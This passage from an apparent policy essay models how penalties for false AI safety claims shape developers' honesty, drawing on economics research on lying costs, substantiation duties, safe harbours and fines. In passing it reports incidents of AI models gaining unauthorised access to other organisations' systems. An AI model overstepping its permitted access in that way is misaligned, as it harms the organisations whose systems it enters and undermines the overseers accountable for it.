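| Just over 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 70 |

Raising the penalty from 20 to 90 makes the receiver trust developers more without making them more honest, so more hidden-risk models reach the market. The receiver does not lose, because it also approves four times as many sound models as hidden-risk ones, but it does not gain either. The whole benefit goes to the sound developers, who each earn pF on average and so have a reason to favour higher penalties, which they never expect to pay. If the receiver is a customer who ignores the danger to strangers, the extra hidden-risk models make the public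 worse off.

When the expected penalty reaches 100, developers gain nothing by lying, even if the receiver believes every claim. The receiver then approves only the 70 sound developers, and its average gain per developer jumps from 0 to 0.7. The change would be less sudden in practice, because a release is worth more to some developers than to others. The share of hidden-risk developers who lie would start to fall below 58% once the penalty exceeded the value of a release for the 42% with the least to gain, and would then fall gradually as the penalty rose.

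### Penalties that depend on somebody believing the lie

Suppose instead that a developer is penalized only if the receiver acts on its false claim. A rejected lie then costs the developer nothing, and an accepted one earns it 100 − pF. Lying is therefore worth trying at any expected penalty below 100, so all 30 hidden-risk developers lie and the receiver refuses everyone. At an expected penalty of 90, the sound developers earn nothing under this rule, whereas they would earn 90 each if every false claim were penalized. Private fraud lawsuits generally have this weakness because someone must have relied on the false statement. A regulator that can fine a developer for the statement itself does not need to show that anyone relied on it.

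If only 10 developers in 100 are hidden-risk, the receiver approves every "safe" claim even when all ten lie. Each liar gains 100 minus the expected penalty, pF, so all ten keep lying until pF reaches 100. A smaller expected penalty changes neither what developers say nor what the receiver does, whether or not it depends on the receiver acting. At 100, the ten liars stop and the receiver's average gain rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The improvement is smaller than in the first case because the receiver was already approving the sound developers.

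### Exaggeration that everyone expects

The developers in these examples either lie or tell the truth, but a real developer can also exaggerate a little. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied speakers for whom lying has a greater downside the further they stray from the truth. The downside might be fines, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying.

The developer in the earlier example wanted the receiver to act on a safety value 0.12 higher than the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. When exaggeration carried no penalty, it could credibly report only whether its model was above or below 0.26. In this version, the developer's payoff falls by the square of the distance between the receiver's decision and the one it wants, plus half the square of the size of any exaggeration. Kartik's formulas then give the claims in this table.

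| True safety | What the developer claims | What the receiver concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Almost every developer exaggerates, but the receiver knows this and discounts their claims. The receiver can therefore work out the exact safety of every model up to about 0.71, which is far more than it could learn when false claims carried no penalty. Developers with models above that level all claim perfect safety, the highest claim possible, so the receiver can only assume that each of these models has the group's average safety.

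The receiver expects developers to exaggerate, so if a developer honestly claims a value of 0.50 for its model, the receiver will assume the true value is 0.29. Developers therefore incur penalties for exaggerations that deceive nobody. As the penalties increase, claims move closer to the truth. If the penalties are small and the developer's interests differ greatly from the receiver's, all developers claim that their models are perfectly safe, so the receiver learns nothing from their claims.

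A moderate penalty helps the receiver here, unlike in the running example. This is partly because the receiver can respond by degrees, giving a slightly safer model slightly more freedom. A regulator that decides how closely to monitor a model could therefore benefit from a moderate penalty, while one that can only approve or refuse may need a penalty large enough to stop the lying. To benefit, the receiver also has to know how much developers usually exaggerate. Someone new to AI who took a claim of 0.73 at face value would be badly misled.

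The theory has some laboratory support. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders persuade receivers with free messages, by burning money, or both. Senders preferred the free messages, and those with the best news started burning money only when their interests differed more from the receiver's. Kartik's model fitted the results best of those the researchers considered.

A well-informed opponent can also help the receiver. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two speakers with opposing interests who both know the truth and face a penalty for misreporting it. Each tells the truth only some of the time. When their reports match, the receiver learns the truth, and when they recommend different actions, the receiver knows that at least one report is false. A rival or a campaign group might fill this role against an AI developer, but only if it knew as much about the model as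 the developer did, and it rarely does.

### Punitive damages and prices

Daughety and Reinganum (1997), in *Everybody Out of the Pool*, applied similar reasoning to dangerous products. In their model, a firm knows how safe its product is, sets a price and makes a safety claim. Customers guess the product's safety from the price and the claim. The firm has to compensate injured customers for only part of their losses. They found that in a broad range of cases, customers could not tell safe products from unsafe ones unless courts also awarded punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish the firm.

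Daughety and Reinganum calculated the smallest punitive damages that would let customers tell the products apart. In theory, enormous damages for misrepresentation would also work, and no firm would ever pay them because none would lie. But they doubted that such threats would be credible, which matters for how large a penalty should be.

In one economic model, customers learn nothing from safety claims that they don't already learn from the price. The penalty for false claims helps by making it unprofitable for an unsafe firm to imitate a safe one. The price of an AI model probably reveals little about its safety, so preventing such imitation would depend more on the penalty alone. *Regulating Product Communication* (Janssen and Roy, 2019) finds that higher fines for lying make firms rely less on prices to signal quality, but may also give competing firms an incentive to disclose too much.

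Daughety and Reinganum also found that competition reduces the punitive damages needed. Similarly, in the running example, if competition cuts the value of approval from 100 to 60, an expected penalty of 60 is then enough to stop lying. It is unclear whether this would hold for advanced AI. Competition lowers profit margins, but in a race where the leader takes most of the market, it could also make an early release more valuable and so increase the penalty required.

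### Penalising claims that nobody tested

Many false claims come from developers that have not checked them. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model is safe, that it gains 100 if its safety claim is believed, and that a false claim carries an expected penalty of 100. If it makes the claim without testing, it sees a 10% chance of being wrong, so it expects to lose 10 to the penalty. If the claim is believed, it therefore earns 100 − 10 = 90 on average. A test costs 15 and has a 90% chance of a good result, which the developer can announce. If the result is bad, it stays silent and gains nothing. Testing first earns 90 − 15 = 75 on average, so the developer doesn't test.

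A *substantiation duty* changes this by requiring developers to test a claim before making it, whether or not the claim is true. If an untested claim carries an extra expected penalty of 20, the developer can't discount that penalty, because it knows it hasn't done the test. The developer now earns 70 by claiming without testing and 75 by testing.

| Rule | Claim without testing | Test first | What the developer does |
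|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 for deliberate lies only | 100 | 75 | Claims without testing |
| Penalty of 100 for any false claim | 90 | 75 | Claims without testing |
| Penalty of 100 for any false claim, plus 20 if untested | 70 | 75 | Tests |

Corts (2013), in *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims*, compared penalties for false claims with penalties for unsubstantiated ones. In Canada, companies accused of making untested claims have argued that a duty to substantiate claims restricts free speech unnecessarily, since the law already bans false claims. Corts shows that adding this duty is often worthwhile because it gives buyers better information than a ban on false claims alone.

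In the example, the penalty for false claims would have to rise from 100 to more than 250 before the developer tested its model. If the developer were 99% sure, the penalty would have to exceed 1,600. A ban on false claims is therefore least likely to make the most confident developers test, and overconfidence is an obvious danger in AI. But once the penalty for false claims is 100, an extra penalty of just over 15, the cost of the test, is enough to make both developers test.

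A very large penalty for false claims can also lead less confident developers to spend too much on testing. With a penalty of 250, a developer that is 50% sure would pay up to 50 for a test, compared with only 20 under the combination of 100 and 20. If the test is worth less than 50 to everyone else, the larger penalty could cause waste.

If only 10% of untested claims are false, the receiver can approve them all and gain 0.5 per developer on average. When the duty makes developers test, the receiver gains 0.9, because developers with bad results stay silent. So an untested claim can still be useful if the developer has good reason for confidence. A strict duty would prevent a developer from giving an informed opinion about a danger that nobody knows how to test, even if it honestly explained how uncertain it was. It would be better to let developers state opinions as opinions, with their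 reasons, and apply the duty to claims that a model has passed a test or that a safeguard works.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, already requires companies to support claims about the benefits and safety of health products with science, according to its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*. Since 1998 the agency has settled or litigated more than 200 cases over false or misleading claims of this kind.

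A law that punishes only deliberate lies makes testing even less attractive, as the first row of the table shows. Taylor (1993) raised this problem with American punitive damages, which in cases about defective designs required proof that the company knew its product was harmful. A company could protect itself by not doing the research. Taylor proposed barring plaintiffs who seek punitive damages from obtaining a company's safety tests. That would make research less risky, but it would also hide some of the best evidence of what the company knew. A substantiation duty addresses the same problem without hiding evidence, because a developer that avoids testing loses the right to make the claim.

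### Staying silent

A developer can avoid any penalty for false claims by saying nothing. Silence does not help a hidden-risk developer in the running example, because all the sound developers speak and the receiver refuses the silent ones. Kartik extended the theory of lying costs to cover silence and similarly found that, if receivers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, a developer does at least as well by telling the truth as by saying nothing.

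This changes if penalties frighten sound developers into silence too. Suppose 10 developers in 100 are hidden-risk and all of them stay silent. If 40 of the 90 sound developers also stay silent, on the advice of cautious lawyers, then hidden-risk developers make up 10 of the 50 silent developers, or 20%. The receiver can then approve the silent developers along with the others, and the ten hidden-risk models reach the market without their developers having said anything false. When 30 in 100 are hidden-risk, those developers can't win approval by staying silent, because the receiver would refuse the silent group even if every sound developer joined it.

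### Vague wording

Developers can also say something too vague to be false. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) explains that US advertising law punishes only factual misstatements. Courts also excuse "puffery", meaning boasts they consider too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable customer to believe, such as "the cheapest prices in the universe". Tushnet objects that judges have little evidence about what customers believe, and proposes excusing claims only when their truth is too hard for a court to assess. "Our model is safe" might escape punishment under either approach, even though many customers would take it seriously.

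If false claims are penalised only when they are precise, a sound developer can show its confidence by being precise. The penalty would deter a hidden-risk developer from copying it, so the receiver could approve precise claims and refuse vague ones. In Kartik's extended model, a sceptical receiver reads a vague claim as the worst value it allows, so it takes "at least 0.4" to mean 0.4. But this reasoning fails if many sound developers are also vague, just as it does if many of them stay silent.

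Vagueness can also help a developer avoid punishment for a lie. Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2019), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, studied a seller who chooses how much to exaggerate and how vaguely to speak. Some customers make allowances for exaggeration and others believe whatever they hear. A regulator questions a sample of customers, compares what they heard with what they got, and fines the seller if the difference is too large to be chance. Vaguer sales talk makes the customers' impressions vary more, so the regulator finds it harder to prove exaggeration. But it also makes the fine larger if the regulator succeeds, so the seller doesn't become as vague as possible.

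In Drugov and Troya-Martinez's model, sellers who exaggerate more also use vaguer language, and both increase if the regulator needs stronger evidence to convict. If a quarter of customers believe whatever they hear, accepting a 10% chance of convicting an honest seller instead of a 5% chance reduces exaggeration by about 31% and vagueness by about 46%, according to the model's formulas. Larger fines also reduce both, but honest sellers pay more in mistaken fines whether the regulator raises fines or accepts weaker evidence.

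Drugov and Troya-Martinez cite a European Commission study of investment advice in which many advisers stressed that a product was "low-risk" without explaining what that meant. AI developers' risk ratings often have the same fault. Google DeepMind dropped a threshold that readers could roughly check and referred instead to "historical rates". A larger penalty for false claims would give other developers a reason to make similar changes. A law could counter this by specifying the form that developers' answers must take, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused in a named test.

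### Do penalties discourage candour?

Opponents of these penalties argue that they would make developers less open. A developer that publishes only what the law requires can't be fined for errors in voluntary disclosures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, raises the case of a developer that discloses a risk before it has a way to reduce it. Without some protection from the legal and reputational consequences, the developer may have a strong reason to keep quiet.

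Penalties are most likely to deter statements that earn a developer little. Suppose volunteering extra information is worth 2 in goodwill, has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and carries an expected penalty of 100 if it does. The penalty costs the developer 5 on average, so the developer withholds the information. It would still make a claim with the same risk that was worth 100 in approvals. Penalties may therefore discourage the disclosures that are most useful to other researchers while leaving most advertising in place. Anthropic's first account of its models' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems missed one of the four incidents. If the company had faced a large fine for an incorrect count, its lawyers might well have advised it not to publish a count.

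Penalties can also discourage developers from improving their models. Lee's *Misleading Labeling and Product Quality* considers a rule that holds a seller liable for any label that misleads a reasonable customer. Under this rule, sellers use favourable labels too rarely. They also put too little effort into providing good but imperfect quality, because they can't advertise it. Lee recommends dismissing cases in which a label misled customers only moderately. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose safeguard blocks 98% of attacks should be able to say so without risking a lawsuit over the other 2%.

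The usual reply is that the law can require developers to report on certain topics. These might include serious incidents, the results of required tests, and known gaps in safeguards. In the example of the extra information, suppose the developer faces an expected penalty of 10 for staying silent. Speaking has a net cost of only 3, so it speaks. The law would have to let developers say when they don't know the answer, or it would push them to guess.

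This reply seems right but incomplete, because nobody can list every topic in advance. New dangers will appear first in areas the law doesn't mention, and developers would still have a reason to keep quiet about them. Making a topic compulsory also doesn't stop a developer from burying its answer in warnings that no risk can be ruled out. One way to protect voluntary disclosures would be to penalise false reassurance but not mistaken reports of danger.

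A law can also include safe harbours, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as lower penalties or immunity for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it. Companies that acted in bad faith or committed certain serious violations would not qualify. A safe harbour would have encouraged Anthropic to look for the fourth incident and report it.

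But lying and then confessing under a safe harbour has to be less attractive than being honest from the start. Suppose a hidden-risk developer lies, sells its model for half of the model's useful life and then confesses. If it keeps the 50 it earned and pays a reduced penalty of 20, it makes a profit of 30 from the lie. The exclusion for bad faith would help if a regulator could prove bad faith. Making every company that confesses also give up what it earned from the false claim would be safer.

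### What happened when the FTC stopped false claims

Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, measured what customers did after the FTC acted against false or unsupported health claims for four American products. One was Frosted Mini-Wheats, which Kellogg's advertised from January 2008 as "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%", although it had not changed the recipe. The others were two Dannon yogurt products, Activia and DanActive, and Airborne, a supplement whose maker said it could ward off colds. All three companies agreed to drop the claims, and the FTC announced each agreement to the press.

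Rao and Wang followed the purchases of tens of thousands of households and allowed for changes in prices and advertising. After the FTC acted, demand fell for all four products, which lost between 12% and 67% of their monthly revenue. Demand fell more than it did after comparison dates when the FTC took no action, and it did not drop significantly for similar products that shoppers were unlikely to buy as substitutes. The false claims stopped at the same time as customers heard bad publicity about them, so the study can't separate the two effects.

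Among Frosted Mini-Wheats buyers, the fall was sharper for households that had never bought the cereal before the claim appeared than for loyal customers. This suggests that many newcomers had believed the claim, contrary to theories in which buyers see through exaggeration. If receivers in the running example believed every claim, all 30 hidden-risk developers would lie at any expected penalty below 100. The receivers would approve everyone and lose 50 per 100 developers. A penalty that is too small therefore does more harm when people are trusting, because false claims continue to persuade them.

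The penalty in the cereal case was small. Rao and Wang estimate that the claim brought Kellogg's $105 million in extra revenue over 32 months, and the company later settled a class-action lawsuit for $4 million. The estimate attributes the whole rise in market share to the claim. If it is roughly right, a profit of about four cents on each extra dollar of revenue would have covered the settlement. Lost trust and other legal costs might have made the claim less profitable in the long run.

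Enforcement can also affect companies the regulator has not accused. Rao and Wang's model shows a steeper fall for Dannon's rival Yoplait than for Activia in the four months after the order against Dannon. They suggest that doubts about Activia may have spread to Yoplait, which sold to similar customers. If the same happened in AI, honest developers would have another reason to want regulators to catch false claims before customers stopped believing any developer.

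Stopping one kind of false claim may send customers to another. In *Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising*, Rao (2018) studied an FTC action that shut down advertisements disguised as news stories for products such as diet aids and teeth whiteners. Interest in the products fell, but the sellers' websites stayed open, and some customers still found the products through ordinary advertisements. Similarly, an AI developer could remove a false claim from its system card but give the same impression in interviews and marketing, unless the law covered those too.

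## How large should the penalty be?

A hidden-risk developer gains nothing by lying once the expected penalty, pF, reaches B, the value of approval to the developer, which is 100 here. If p is the probability that a false claim is caught and punished, the penalty F must be at least B/p. If investigators catch and punish 40% of false claims, the minimum is 100/0.4 = 250. If they catch and punish only 10%, it is 1,000.

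In 1968 the economist Gary Becker used this kind of calculation to argue for higher fines and fewer investigations. Investigations cost money, but a government can raise a fine at almost no cost. A fine of 1,000 with a 10% chance of punishment deters as well as a fine of 250 with a 40% chance, and it needs only a quarter of the investigating. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates the argument that, as long as the fine is less than the most an offender can pay, the government can raise it, investigate less and deter exactly as much. Taken literally, this would mean ruinous fines and very few investigators. The argument is harder to apply to safety claims because some false claims are honest errors and some developers cannot pay large fines.

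### Honest errors set an upper limit

Suppose a sound developer that calls its model safe has a 5% chance of a penalty (q = 0.05). It might be penalized because investigators misread the evidence or because it made a sincere mistake about a detail. If the receiver approves every claim, a sound developer earns 100 − 0.05F on average by claiming its model is safe. It stays silent once the penalty F exceeds B/q = 100/0.05 = 2,000.

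| Penalty | Average gain from a lie | Average gain from a sound developer's claim | Who claims to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 95 | Sound developers and some liars |
| 250 | 0 | 87.5 | Sound developers |
| 1,000 | −300 | 50 | Sound developers |
| 3,000 | −1,100 | −50 | Nobody |

The workable range therefore runs from 250 to 2,000. If lawmakers knew all the numbers, they would choose 250, because a higher penalty costs sound developers more without deterring any more lies. But nobody knows p with any precision. If it is 0.2, a penalty of 250 leaves liars with a profit of 50. A penalty of about 700 is safer, because it works as long as p is above one in seven and q is below that.

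The range is this wide only because a liar is eight times as likely to be punished as a sound developer. If p were 0.1, the range would shrink to between 1,000 and 2,000, and if p and q were equal, no penalty would work. Better investigations widen the range, but a larger fine doesn't change it.

Investigating fewer claims does not narrow the range either, provided that investigators are just as careful with each one. If they examine a quarter as many, p falls to 0.1 and q to 0.0125, and the range becomes 1,000 to 8,000. A sound developer facing a fine of 1,000 then expects to lose 12.5, the same as before. Becker's argument still holds in this case, even though investigators make honest errors. It fails if the government saves money by doing each investigation badly, because p may then fall while q rises.

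Developers also differ in what they stand to gain. Suppose a release is worth 500 to a leading developer and 20 to a small one. A penalty must reach 1,250 to stop the leader from lying, but a small sound developer stops making claims if the penalty is above 400, so no single fine suits both. With the same p and q, a penalty set at any multiple between 2.5 and 20 of what the claim was worth deters lies and keeps sound developers talking, whatever their size. A fine based on a company's total revenue is a rough substitute, but it could be far too small for a young company whose next model is worth much more than its current sales.

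In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when regulators who have only noisy test results can keep out AI providers that break a rule without driving away those that follow it. They prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of two rule-breaking providers' results also breaks the rule. Some sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model to be right more than 70% of the time on each of two tests. One model scores 95% and 60%, another scores 60% and 95%, and both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of these models at random scores 77.5% on both tests and passes.

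The provider's expected penalty is the average of the penalties for the two failing models. Penalties high enough to deter a provider from using either of those models also deter it from using the mixture, and they deter any honest provider whose single model scores 77.5% on both tests. A rule that covers only one of the tests does not have this problem. Penalties should therefore work better for separate claims that each earn the developer something, such as permission for one use of a model, than for a single claim that the model passes every test.

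### Developers that cannot pay

A fine deters a developer only up to the amount it can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. If a hidden-risk developer has assets of only 200, the most it can expect to lose by lying is 0.4 × 200 = 80, whether the official fine is 250 or 2,000. It therefore lies, and no fine will stop it until p rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

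The more serious objection to Becker's conclusion is that a government with few investigators can't compensate by setting fines higher than developers can pay. Leading AI companies can pay large fines, but if the chance of catching a false claim is very low, as it may be for the claims that matter most, the necessary fine could exceed everything they own. A company that expects to fail if it falls behind its rivals has even less to lose.

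Shavell shows that limited assets also make companies less careful, and that the form of the law can partly correct for this. Suppose a precaution costs 15 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the accident would do 1,000 of damage, the precaution saves 50 on average and is well worth taking. But a developer with assets of 200 that must pay for every accident saves only 5% of 200, or 10, so it skips the precaution. If the law instead makes it pay only when it has skipped the precaution, it spends the 15 to avoid an expected loss of 10% of 200, or 20. A substantiation duty has the same advantage, because a developer that has done the required tests escapes the penalty.

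Voluntary insurance is unlikely to solve the problem, because a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer would not have to bear if uninsured. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they take part in a risky activity. Such requirements can improve companies' decisions about whether to go ahead and how careful to be, but they can also shut out small companies whose work would have been worthwhile. Insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions they take, and an AI developer's precautions would be as hard for an insurer to observe as for anyone else.

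Insurance suits accidents better than lies, because a developer whose insurer paid its fines for false claims would have little reason to stop making them. For lies, it makes more sense to require a bond or to withdraw approval for the model. Withdrawing approval takes away future earnings, so it penalizes even a developer with no cash.

### Is it ever better to tolerate some lies?

The range from 250 to 2,000 applies if the aim is to stop every deliberate lie. Several economists have found that buyers or society can be better off with a smaller penalty, for different reasons, most of which involve how false claims affect prices.

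*False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) models a single seller whose product is either good or bad, and buyers cannot tell which. In its example, a bad product is worth 0 to a buyer and a good one is worth 1.5. In both cases, the buyer's taste adds an amount between 0 and 1. The two kinds are equally likely, and both cost nothing to supply.

A seller that admits its product is bad does best by charging 0.50. Half of the buyers pay this, so it earns 0.25. If buyers believed every claim, a liar could charge all of them 1.50 and earn 1.50. Stopping all lying therefore takes a penalty of 1.50 − 0.25 = 1.25. If every seller of a bad product lies, buyers expect an average quality of 0.75, and the most a seller can earn from them is about 0.766. This is 0.516 more than it would earn by being honest, so every such seller lies if the penalty is below 0.516.

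| Penalty | Sellers of bad products that lie | Price of a product advertised as good | Average gain per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.516 | All | 0.875 | 0.383 |
| 0.75 | Half | 1.00 | 0.406 |
| 1.25 or more | None | 1.50 | 0.313 |

Buyers do best at a penalty of 0.75, where their average gain is 30% higher than when nobody lies. Some sellers lie at that penalty, so buyers doubt all products advertised as good and sellers have to cut their prices. Among 100 sellers with one potential buyer each, the buyers facing the 50 good sellers save 0.50 each, or 25 in total. The buyers facing the 25 liars are worse off by 0.625 each on average, or about 15.6 in total. Buyers' net gain is therefore about 9.4.

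The lower penalty also puts more bad products into use, 37.5 per 100 potential buyers instead of 25. If each of the extra 12.5 does more than 0.75 of harm to strangers, that harm outweighs everything the buyers gained. That threshold is only half the price of a good product when nobody lies, and a dangerous AI model could easily do far more harm relative to its price.

Rhodes and Wilson favour eliminating false claims in many cases where the bad product is particularly damaging or unsafe. They contrast such cases with that of the painkiller Nurofen, whose manufacturer sold four "specific" versions in Australia at twice the price of the ordinary one, although the products were effectively identical. The company brought in an estimated A$45 million this way and paid a fine of A$6 million. Rhodes and Wilson suggest that this moderate fine may have been about right because nobody suffered physical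 harm.

A low penalty also weakens the incentive to make a good product. Rhodes and Wilson consider a seller that can improve its product. For penalties up to the level at which lying stops, the seller makes an improvement only if it costs less than the penalty. It would therefore reject an improvement costing 1 at a penalty of 0.75 but make it at a penalty of 1.25. Some lying can still be best for buyers, but the ideal penalty is higher than when the seller can't change quality. AI developers can choose how much to spend on safety, which is another reason to set a high penalty for them.

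#### Claims that nobody can afford to test

Another argument for limited penalties does not depend on prices. Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, considers companies that have some idea of how good their products are but would have to pay to find out for certain. Suppose one developer is 90% sure that its model is sound, another is only 30% sure, and a conclusive test costs 95. Neither will pay for the test, since even the confident developer has only a 90% chance of a result worth 100.

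If a false claim carries an expected penalty of 500, the confident developer earns 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50 by calling its model safe. The doubtful one would lose 250, so it stays silent. The receiver can therefore infer that a developer making the claim is 90% sure, and gains 0.5 on average by approving its model. Once the expected penalty passes 1,000, the confident developer stays silent too. If the two kinds are equally common, 40% of the silent developers are hidden-risk, and the receiver has to refuse them all.

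Corts calls the confident developer's statement a speculative claim, and concludes that a regulator should tolerate some false claims of this kind. This fits AI fairly well, because nobody has a good test for some of the worst risks at any price. But the receiver in the example loses only 4 by approving a hidden-risk model. If it lost 20, it would refuse even developers that were 90% sure, so their claims would be useless to it. For catastrophic risks, a developer would have to be far surer than that before its untested opinion was worth protecting.

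#### Rivals that look the same

Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino (2015), in *How Limiting Deceptive Practices Harms Consumers*, go further and find that buyers can be best off with no fine. In their model, two sellers compete for one buyer, who knows that one product is good and the other bad but not which is which. Suppose the good one is worth 16 to the buyer and the bad one 10. If the fine is at least 6, the bad seller does not try to pass for the good one. The good seller then charges 6, the full difference in value, and the buyer is left with a net gain of 10.

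If there is no fine, both sellers claim to be good and the buyer cannot tell them apart. The sellers undercut each other until the price falls to zero, and the buyer gets a product worth 13 on average for nothing. A fine of 4 is the worst of the three for the buyer. It is too small to stop the bad seller from lying, but it raises the price to 4 because the bad seller has to cover the fine, which leaves the buyer with 9 on average.

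Compared with the strong fine, having no fine leaves the buyer 3 better off and the good seller 6 worse off. The two sellers and the buyer together are worse off, because half the time the buyer gets the bad product. Piccolo and colleagues also find that the result depends on competition. With only one seller, the best fine in the same example is 3. For AI, the buyer's gain would come from a price war between developers that nobody could tell apart, and half of the models in use would be the worse ones. If a worse model did more than 6 of harm to third parties, the harm would outweigh the buyer's gain.

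#### When weak fines are worse than none

A different problem arises when buyers already learn about quality from prices. In the model of Janssen and Roy, two firms compete, good products cost more to make, and a firm can pay to tell buyers directly that its product is good. With no fine for lying, buyers ignore such statements and treat a high price as a sign of quality. But a firm with a bad product will copy the high price unless it earns enough at a low price. To earn that much, it must win some customers even when its rival's product is better, and the rival would have served those customers better.

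A low fine makes direct claims somewhat more believable, so firms with good products start paying to make them to win customers. But the fine is too small to stop firms with bad products from being tempted to copy those with good ones, so bad products keep some of their sales. Society then bears the expense of the communication as well as the harm from poor purchases. Janssen and Roy find that a low fine is always worse for society than no fine, unless communication is too expensive for firms to use at all.

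A high fine removes the temptation to lie. If telling the truth is cheap, good firms do so and win all the customers. If it is expensive, good firms can recover the cost only when prices stay high, and bad firms then keep some of their customers. In that case, having no fine would be better. Good and bad firms can both earn less under a fine, which may explain why whole industries sometimes lobby against one.

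Without a fine, AI customers would be less well informed than the buyers in this example, because AI prices are a poor guide to safety. The cost of telling the truth matters more, because convincing evidence is expensive. A government that introduces high penalties should also make it cheaper to back up true claims, for example with standard tests and confidential reporting.

| Study | Why a smaller penalty can be better | Main assumptions | What follows for severe AI risks |
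|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes and Wilson | Doubt about claims lowers prices | One seller; only buyers suffer from bad quality | Stop all deliberate lies |
| Corts | Confident firms can speak without an expensive test | Testing is expensive; false claims do limited harm | Keep penalties finite, but give little weight to untested claims |
| Piccolo and colleagues | Rivals that look alike cut their prices | Two sellers of fairly similar quality | Little, since cheaper models do not help the victims |
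| Janssen and Roy | Firms avoid paying to make claims | Two sellers; prices reveal quality | Avoid weak fines and make true claims cheap to support |

The case for tolerating lies is therefore reasonable for claims about how well a chatbot writes or how quickly it answers, because the customer who gets the worse product also gets the lower price. It is weak for claims about biological weapons or loss of control, because the people at risk may not be customers. For those claims, the penalty should be high enough to stop deliberate lying, especially since smaller penalties did not benefit the receiver in the running example.

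### How large a discount for owning up?

A safe harbour offers a discount to developers that report their own false claims. To set its size, Kaplow and Shavell propose charging those who confess the amount they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. With a penalty of 250 and p = 0.4, this is 100. A slightly lower charge makes confessing the better choice. Lying is hardly more attractive than before, because its expected cost is about 100 whether or not the developer confesses.

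Confessions save money mainly by reducing the number of investigations. Suppose 20 developers in 100 lie because their releases are worth more than 100 to them. Without confessions, investigators who want to catch 40% of the liars have to examine 40 of the 100 developers. If the 20 liars confess, investigators need to examine only 40% of the remaining 80, or 32. Confessors also pay a fixed amount instead of an uncertain one, which matters to companies that dislike risk. Kaplow and Shavell show that investigations can be so expensive that a government does best to have none, but that some are always worthwhile once offenders can confess.

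Their rule is harder to apply to mistakes that a developer notices later, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the penalty is 250, a developer that keeps quiet about the mistake expects to lose only 12.5, so a charge of 100 for confessing would give it a strong reason to say nothing. But if the regulator charged everyone who confessed only 12.5, developers could profit by lying deliberately and confessing afterwards.

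Taking away what a developer earned from a false claim deters deliberate lies, but it can also discourage a developer that made the claim innocently from reporting the error. If the developer has earned 60 and faces a 5% chance of a 250 penalty for the false claim, its expected loss from staying silent is 12.5, so it would rather stay silent than hand over 60. The law can correct this with a separate penalty for concealment. The two penalties have to total at least 60/0.05 = 1,200, so the one for concealment has to be at least 950.

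American law already penalizes failures to report in other fields. Kaplow and Shavell note that companies can be fined or their staff imprisoned for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, in addition to any penalty for the release itself. Drivers commit a crime if they leave the scene of an accident without reporting it. For AI developers, the penalty for concealment should apply only if the company knew about the error. Proving knowledge will often require internal messages or a witness. Because the knowledge requirement rewards companies for not looking for errors, the law would also need to require some searches.

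### Penalties that grow with the size of the lie

If every false claim carries the same fine, a developer that has decided to lie has no reason to keep the lie small. A flat fine is also harsh on a developer that gets a figure slightly wrong by mistake. Penalties that increase with the size of the misstatement can help with both problems.

Suppose a developer gains e by exaggerating by an amount e, and the penalty is a weight w multiplied by e². The developer does best by exaggerating by 1/(2w), which is 0.10 at a weight of 5 and 0.05 at a weight of 10. Raising the weight shrinks the exaggeration but never eliminates it, because the penalty for a very small lie is tiny compared with the gain. At a weight of 10, the penalty is 0.004 for an honest error of 0.02 and 2.5 for a lie of 0.5.

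*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a scheme based on the same idea. A developer states how often customers will use its system for each kind of task, and auditors test the system on that mix. The developer can pass more easily by falsely claiming that customers will mostly use the system for easy tasks. The regulator later compares the stated mix with actual use and sets a penalty that depends on the squared differences.

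To test this, deVadoss simulated 500 cases with eight kinds of task each. The limit on a system's failure rate was 5%, and passing the audit was worth 1 to the developer. In 421 cases, the system's true failure rate was above the limit. The last column of the table gives the chance that these systems passed anyway.

| Penalty weight | Cases in which honesty paid best | Unsafe systems that passed |
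|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

At a penalty weight of 10, about as many unsafe systems passed as when every developer told the truth. Developers still had a reason to misreport their figures in about one case in eight, but by too little to matter. Making honesty the best choice in every case would have required a weight of 939. deVadoss concludes that a regulator should decide how much hidden failure it can tolerate and set the penalty accordingly, instead of trying to ensure perfect honesty.

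A squared penalty can also allow Corts's speculative claims, because it lets a developer give its honest opinion without pretending to know more than it does. Suppose a developer is 90% sure its model is sound and must state a probability, which the regulator later scores against 1 if the model proves sound and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error is 0.09 if the developer says 90% and 0.10 if it says 100%. With a weight of 1,000, claiming certainty raises the average penalty by 10.

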